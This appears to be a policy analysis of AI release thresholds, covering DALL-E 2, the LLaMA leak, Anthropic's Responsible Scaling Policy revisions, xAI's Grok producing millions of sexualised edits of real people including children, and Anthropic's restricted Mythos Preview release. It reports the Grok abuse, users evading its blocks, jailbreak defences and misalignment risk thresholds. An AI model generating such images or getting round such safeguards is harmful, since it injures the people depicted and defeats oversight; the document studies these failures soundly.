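In the online essay *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Stephen Casper, Phillip Christoffersen and Rui-Jie Yew blamed both companies. They said OpenAI's safeguards had worked well, though their evidence was mainly that Reddit users had tried and failed to make pornography. But they argued that OpenAI had shown others what was possible and published much of its method. Less than five months later, people could download a comparable model and train it further on three to five pictures of a particular person. OpenAI's risk report for DALL-E 2 had barely considered that others might copy the model.

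Casper and colleagues thought that such generators were probably inevitable, but that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time. They did not estimate how long OpenAI could have delayed them by staying silent. In its launch announcement, Stability credited DALL-E 2 as one influence among several and described Stable Diffusion as building on the team's own earlier research, so it might have appeared fairly soon anyway.

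OpenAI ended DALL-E 2's waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. It credited better safety systems and did not mention competition. By then the list protected the public much less, because anyone it kept out could download a model with weaker safeguards. Stability AI gave up trying to control who had its weights. In a May 2023 submission to the US House of Representatives, it described itself as committed to releasing its models openly (Stability AI, 2023).

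### LLaMA spreads beyond approved researchers

In February 2023, Meta let researchers download its language model LLaMA, approving them case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan and copies spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. The AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

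US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in June 2023 that its vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In their view, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (ETCentric, *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*). They were judging Meta's vetting from outside, but Stable Diffusion had already leaked in much the same way half a year before LLaMA.

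Meta responded that it remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July, Meta stopped limiting access to researchers and offered the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company would hold a model back after "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", if it felt that publishing the weights would be irresponsible, according to *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024). As he described it, the decision depended on how Meta felt at the time. Meta could have made this a capability threshold by naming the abilities it meant and the tests for them.

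### Fear of speeding up a race

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the development of very advanced AI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer worried about this might hold back even a model that nobody could misuse, because an impressive release can persuade rivals to spend more and test less.

In its essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed, and released it publicly in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most standard tests, so it was no longer waiting for others to catch up.

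Anthropic could have written its reason as a test by choosing a set of public benchmarks and promising to hold Claude back until it scored no more than a stated margin above the best available model. The test would have been cheap to run, although outsiders could not have checked the scores of a model they could not use. But competitors would have controlled when the pause ended. If one of them had released a stronger model, Anthropic would have been free to release Claude, however dangerous both models were. A threshold for limiting a race therefore can't replace one for preventing misuse.

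OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, the same day as Claude. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and adjustments before launch, and gives the danger of a race as one reason for the wait. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour. After the adjustments, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content. OpenAI had not set a required reduction before testing began.

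Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would both reduce acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay. By then, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been using an early version for five weeks.

A company could promise to delay a release whenever forecasters expect it to bring rivals' next models forward by more than, say, three months. If it published the forecasts, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise. The forecasts themselves would be much harder to check, because nobody can observe how quickly rivals would have moved if the company had waited. OpenAI did not turn its forecasting exercise into a rule. Its December 2023 safety framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities in its own models, but not for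 how much a release might speed up competitors.

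## Anthropic's written promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and included an explicit promise to pause. It was the first framework of its kind from an AI company, published three months before OpenAI's. Anthropic left the promise in the policy through three revisions and removed it in February 2026.

### The 2023 rule

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the leading models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which might give information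 about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Each level required two sets of measures. Anthropic had to put containment measures, mostly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. The company promised to pause training, delay releases or do both whenever its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" required at a given level.

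Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in technique. The company aimed to have the tests trigger when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a test triggers at 10 units and the danger begins at 60. A model that reaches 9.9 units without triggering the test can grow to about 40 before the next one, which leaves some room below 60 for training to continue while staff run the tests.

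If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would stop training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and amend the policy before continuing. Otherwise, it could resume only after defining the next level and putting the containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

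Anthropic set a less strict rule for models already on sale. If it found that a released model was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. It expected the early trigger to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

Anthropic's promise included a trigger, an immediate response and a condition for resuming, almost none of which had been in OpenAI's plan for GPT-2. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its measures of danger were less complete. It set a threshold for self-copying of 50 percent success on tasks listed in an appendix. It was still developing the tests for biological weapons, and it warned that experts disagreed about the threats.

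Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks as its baseline for misuse. It ruled out comparison with other companies' language models to avoid a race to the bottom, in which one company's dangerous model would become an excuse for the next. It allowed for one exception, under which it might consult governments and then loosen its own restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

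### Version 2 and the burden of proof

In version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was well short of each capability threshold, using strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to test a version without safety training, since a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. If they could not make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new burden of proof favoured caution, but it made the rule harder to check, because outsiders can compare a test score with a set limit more easily than they can judge an argument.

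Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy. It doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict abilities so precisely. Anthropic (2026) lists the ways the company had failed to follow the first version exactly in its first year. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

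By version 2, the policy had added steps before withdrawing a model. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing requests on one subject to a weaker model. Among measures that were safe enough, Anthropic would choose those that disrupted customers least. If no interim measure was adequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

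A footnote widened the exception for rivals. It said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. This argument measured marginal risk against a baseline that included competitors' models, an approach Anthropic had rejected in 2023.

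Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for automating AI research in two. It also dropped its 2023 promise to work out the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

### Claude Opus 4: a danger Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic would measure this help, which it called uplift, by comparing what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up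 to a year. The fixed date kept the baseline from rising with each new model, though Anthropic conceded that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

The policy did not state how much uplift would count as significant. Anthropic was unsure exactly where to set the threshold, and it kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

The evidence on biological risk was inconclusive. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people carry out physical experiments, but the results were still ambiguous in February 2026. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time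 they finish.

Because of this uncertainty, version 2 required ASL-3 safeguards even though Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The safeguards were ready, so the policy did not require a delay. Anthropic had published its plans for them in October 2024, including vetting for customers who needed looser restrictions, real-time misuse classifiers, slower and closer checks afterwards, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks quickly. The company could apply the safeguards and release the model at the same time, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done if the classifiers had not worked.

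The policy required safeguards that made it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources could consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It did not specify how many hours testers had to spend trying to get such help or what result counted as a pass. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

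Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. Under version 2.2, in force from May 14, it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The company reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. A jailbreak may be more likely, but weights that an insider stole and posted online would also reach many people. Even if the change was sensible, a standard constrains a company less when the company can change it just before it applies.

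Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers, and found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. But by early 2026 it was having similar trouble with another threshold, for models that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. On February 10, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

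### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares it with the earlier versions. They found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
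| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures first, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at the highest threshold for AI research | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
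| Automated AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, starting at the level of a junior researcher | One higher threshold, with a case recommended for the whole industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the policy | No longer part of it |

The two versions also treat competitors differently. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower if others were careless. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

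An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the two situations in which the company must delay. Both involve a model that crosses the new threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. If computing power and training efficiency each normally triple in a year, normal progress is a ninefold increase per year. Doubling the speed would produce two years of that progress in one year, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

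In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor only finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

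If a single careless competitor is close behind, neither situation applies and Anthropic has no duty to wait. Outsiders would struggle to tell when the duty begins, because it depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. A model that made biological weapons much easier to produce, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger the duty. Anthropic would have to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, but Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't maintain them. Anthropic remains free to pause for other reasons, and it did pause general releases in November 2026.

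### Roadmaps, risk reports and later revisions

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

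Every three to six months, the company must also publish a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that add significantly to certain risks. The report has to assess the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Otherwise, outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it.

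Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Specific claims like this are easier for critics to dispute than a bare announcement that a model is safe to release. But Anthropic still writes the report and decides what the public may read.

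By July 2026 the company had revised the policy four more times:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. The company also clarified that "doubling" referred to the speed of AI progress and not to researchers' productivity.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May 26) changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It now depends on whether a model can stand in for the few experts whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need.
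- Version 3.4 (July 8) narrowed the research threshold again. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company also no longer had to show the full Risk Report to all regular staff, only to at least 200 employees.

Version 3.4 was still in force on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

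Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were ambiguous, which made its case weak, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the standards for more capable models on its own. It cited the research institute RAND, which had said the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher standards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

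RAND's judgment supports only part of that argument, because it concerns Security Level 5, while the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is roughly Level 4.

Anthropic also justified the new policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

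Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop for a long time, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not believe they had made unreasonable decisions. He also argued that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The target of resisting jailbreaks had brought many departments together on one problem, whereas nobody could see how to reach the higher standards in time.

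This is a strong objection to how Anthropic built its thresholds. At ASL-3, treating a model as dangerous until staff could show otherwise meant adding a set of classifiers. At the next level, the same rule could have halted the company's main business on evidence that was no clearer. But the pressure Karnofsky described arose partly because Anthropic judged its own models. An outside evaluator with the power to declare a threshold crossed might have eased that pressure without removing the pause.

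### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on, in some cases when choosing where to work. Some recalled employees assuring them that the policy was binding. The company had encouraged people to see it as binding. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming British government proposals, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

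Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He argued that people should judge each change on its merits and not presume that loosening a commitment is wrong.

This reply fits version 2 better than version 1. The 2023 policy did include a procedure for amendments, but its only exception involving competitors was for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. Anthropic added the broader exception in October 2024. Anyone who relied on the promise in its first year had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not cancel it.

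Anthropic also removed the rule openly and explained why, which is different from releasing a model in violation of it. But by Karnofsky's account, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they did not expect the same reaction if the company disclosed high risk in a Risk Report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which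 would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports, and suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

Anthropic could instead have given up only the promises tied to standards it thought out of reach. It could have kept an unconditional promise to hold back or withdraw any model for which it could not maintain ASL-3 safeguards, a standard it had already met. Holding back one model costs far less than halting training, and the company could have kept selling its earlier models in the meantime.

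Even that promise would have lasted only as long as Anthropic's board wanted, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. The company could have bound itself more firmly by requiring the Trust's consent to any weakening of the rule, or, say, a year's notice before a weaker version took effect.

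## Grok's image editing in early 2026: misuse on a large scale after release

Anthropic's promise to pause concerned catastrophes that nobody had yet seen, while the misuse of Grok took place in public. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users openly on X, the social network that Musk also owns. From late December 2025, users told Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted the results. xAI had already made the image editing generally available, and restricted it only after Grok had produced a vast number of such pictures.

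### Late December to early January

Grok could make images from August 2024. By May 2025, journalists were reporting that users were using it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. The practice became a craze at the end of the year. A user could reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered photo publicly. On December 29, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Musk took part at first, reposting images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

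News outlets were reporting the new wave of misuse by December 31. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others had Grok add blood and bruises. On January 2, French ministers reported the pictures to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal". The same day, journalists reviewed ten minutes of requests to Grok and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis. Outside analysts tracked Grok for 24 hours from January 5 and estimated that it was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. They made this estimate before xAI first restricted the tool on January 9.

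### How many images Grok made

Two larger counts followed on January 22. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000.

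If the sample was random, the total has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way at 95 percent confidence. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins don't account for classification mistakes. CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and a person's age is hard to judge from a picture. CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the estimated 3 million sexualised images may include some made with the subject's consent.

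The New York Times (2026) ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted from January 1 to 7. One model identified images containing women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which heise online's *Analyses* called a conservative reading of the results. CCDH's total is higher partly because it included men and children and covered eleven days. Its figure for women was almost two million, according to Newswav, so the two estimates for women are close.

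Both counts covered only what Grok posted on X. Grok's separate website and app could produce more graphic material, which outsiders could not sample in the same way. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 800 pieces of content recovered from the website and app, and judged that almost a tenth showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. Because the collection was not a random sample, it cannot be used to estimate the total.

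### xAI's restrictions and its account of them

In the first days of January, X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that X removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI answered journalists' questions with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

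On January 9, Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. This restricted only requests made to the Grok account on X, and other users could still undress people with X's own "Edit image" button and on Grok's website and app. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) also noted that non-subscribers could still edit images. Charging for access may make abusers easier to identify, but anyone who pays can still create abusive images.

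On January 14, the company went further and said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It kept the limit to subscribers as an "extra layer of protection" and said it would block such images in places where they are illegal (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*). It also promised to remove child sexual abuse material and report people who sought it to law enforcement.

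Musk said the same day that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement and CCDH's count can both be accurate, because CCDH counted sexualised images of children, which need not show nudity. Musk addressed only naked images, so he left most of the complaint unanswered.

The new block did not work reliably. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that users could still make the edits, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. The standalone app reportedly continued to undress real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In March, xAI limited image generation on the website and app to paying subscribers as well.

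| Date | Event | Days after the December 31 reports |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | X offers the editing feature | 2 days before |
| December 31 | News outlets describe the new wave | 0 |
| January 9, 2026 | First restriction: the Grok account makes images only for paying subscribers | 9 |
| January 14 | Company announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | 14 |
| January 26 | Journalists report that users can still undress people without consent | 26 |
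| June 11 | Journalists report that Grok still hosts sexualised deepfakes of famous women | 162 |

xAI took nine days to impose its first restriction and fourteen to impose the first one aimed at the harm itself. An effective restriction took longer, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June. Counting from the reports of May 2025, xAI took about eight months to impose the first restriction.

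### Blocks and investigations

Three governments cut off access within a week of the first restriction, and all three restored it within about three weeks. Malaysia did so after X added safety measures, and the Philippines after xAI committed to removing specific tools. Regulators with the power to fine the company have taken much longer.

| Authority | First step | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
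| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10 | Restored access on February 1 |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 11 | Restored access on January 23 |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on January 16 | Restored access on January 21 |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Open, with no provisional finding announced |
| European Commission | Announced an investigation on January 26 | Open in early December |
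| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on February 3 | Said in April that their investigation would go on after Musk missed a hearing |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigated Grok's image generation | Found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law |

California's attorney general and the British and Irish data protection authorities also opened investigations in January and February. Irish police had 244 cases involving Grok by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Three teenagers from Tennessee, the city of Baltimore and the British MP Jess Asato are among those who have sued.

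Ofcom called the January 14 change a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On February 3 it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, which left it with X, the company that runs the social network (Digital Policy Alert). Ofcom has warned that British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). This made the standalone version of Grok, where the restrictions were weakest, the hardest part of the service for Ofcom to regulate.

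Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. On October 14 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, dropping the questions about protecting children from pornography for the time being. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have the site blocked.

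The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

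Since December 2, 2026, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has banned systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans systems put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). The second part of the ban amounts to a safeguard standard, because a general-purpose tool like Grok can violate it even if nobody designed it for this use. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law before it had enforced its existing one.

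### xAI's framework and the missing rule

The safety framework that xAI (2025) had in force during these weeks is dated December 30, 2025, the day after X offered the editing feature. It covers malicious use and loss of control, concentrating on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other disasters, and does not mention sexual images. The most relevant part is a general policy that Grok should decline requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. That policy could cover many of the requests users made in January, but xAI set no numerical threshold for it and no consequence if Grok failed to follow it.

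xAI did set two numerical limits, one on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry and one on dishonesty. Both are scores on tests, and neither depends on what users actually do. They had already appeared in the framework that xAI (2025) published in August.

xAI wrote in its framework that it monitored the public's exchanges with Grok on X and responded rapidly to the risks the framework covered. It also listed public comments on X as a way to spot incidents. If it judged that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, it "may temporarily fully shut down" that system. California law, which the framework follows, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Millions of separate humiliations don't fit that definition, however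 serious they are in total. The framework therefore set no level of such abuse at which staff should act, even though xAI was monitoring the platform where it happened.

The next version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, adds large-scale manipulation to the main risks, describes monitoring social media for patterns of use, and lists fundamental rights among the interests a model could harm. Its four main risk domains still leave out sexual images, and its incident response rules set no count or rate of misuse that would require a shutdown.

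### A threshold that xAI could have used

xAI could have written a misuse threshold for this harm with little difficulty. Suppose it had promised to check a random sample of 1,000 of Grok's public images every day. At the rates CCDH found, each sample would have contained about 650 sexualised images. The company could have set its limit at 1 percent, 10 percent or 50 percent and exceeded it every time. The exact level is often the hardest part of a threshold to justify, but here the choice would hardly have mattered.

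The natural pause threshold for sexualised images of children is a single confirmed case. At CCDH's rate of 0.5 percent, a sample of 1,000 images would contain about five of them, and the chance of finding none would be below 1 percent. Reviewers could check five images by hand in minutes, so errors by the sorting software need not have delayed a decision.

Consent would have been harder to measure, because xAI could not tell from a photo whether the person in it had agreed. A rule could avoid this problem by covering all edits that put real people in revealing clothing, as xAI's block did on January 14. That would inconvenience people who wanted such edits of themselves, but the inconvenience is minor compared with the abuse.

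A threshold also needs a deadline. If xAI had been required to disable these edits within 24 hours of the December 31 reports, it would have had to act by January 1, eight days before its first restriction and thirteen before the announced block. At CCDH's average rate, Grok made about 1.9 million sexualised images from January 2 to 8, including about 15,000 of children. An effective block would have prevented most of them, but one as easy to evade as the January block would have prevented far fewer. The rule would therefore also have needed a condition for restoring the feature, such as testers failing to get a forbidden edit from the website, the app or X.

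Grok was producing nearly 300,000 sexualised images a day, so even a quick response would have come after many people had been harmed. xAI would have done better to test the feature before release. The reports of May 2025 had already shown which requests to try, and its staff could have tried them on a set of photographs before December 29. OpenAI had taken more care with DALL-E 2, blocking realistic faces before it opened access widely.

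A written rule might not have changed much at xAI. The abuse was in plain view, and Musk joked about it, writing on January 2 that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. Vergnolle thinks Grok lacked safeguards by choice, and cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company that doesn't want to stop can ignore its own threshold. But staff who wanted to switch the feature off would have had a rule to cite, and regulators could have pointed to a broken promise on January 2 instead of spending most of a year establishing X's duties.

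The threshold would have been easy to apply because the misuse was frequent, mostly public and quick to recognise. Requests for help with a biological weapon would be rare and private, and might look much like a student's questions, so a daily sample of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly miss them.

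## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: release to defenders only

xAI restricted Grok's image editing only after people had misused it on a large scale. Three months later, Anthropic restricted a model from the day it was announced. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that use them. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it would give access only to organisations that would use the model to find and fix such flaws.

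The same day, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that normally accompanies a general release. It was the company's first for a model it was not releasing generally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing safeguards for later models that it would release generally. The card also gave outsiders some of the evidence for the restriction, which most of them could not have gathered themselves.

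### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision to restrict the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy had taken effect on February 24, the same day Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff.

Anthropic assessed four risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, but it was less sure that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold for automated research than it had been about any earlier model. Cyberattacks were not among the four risks, so Anthropic made one of its most cautious release decisions case by case, without having set a level of hacking ability that would require it to limit a release.

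### How Anthropic and others tested the model

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Anthropic had mostly measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from one public collection on all ten attempts, so Anthropic needed harder tests to measure its ability.

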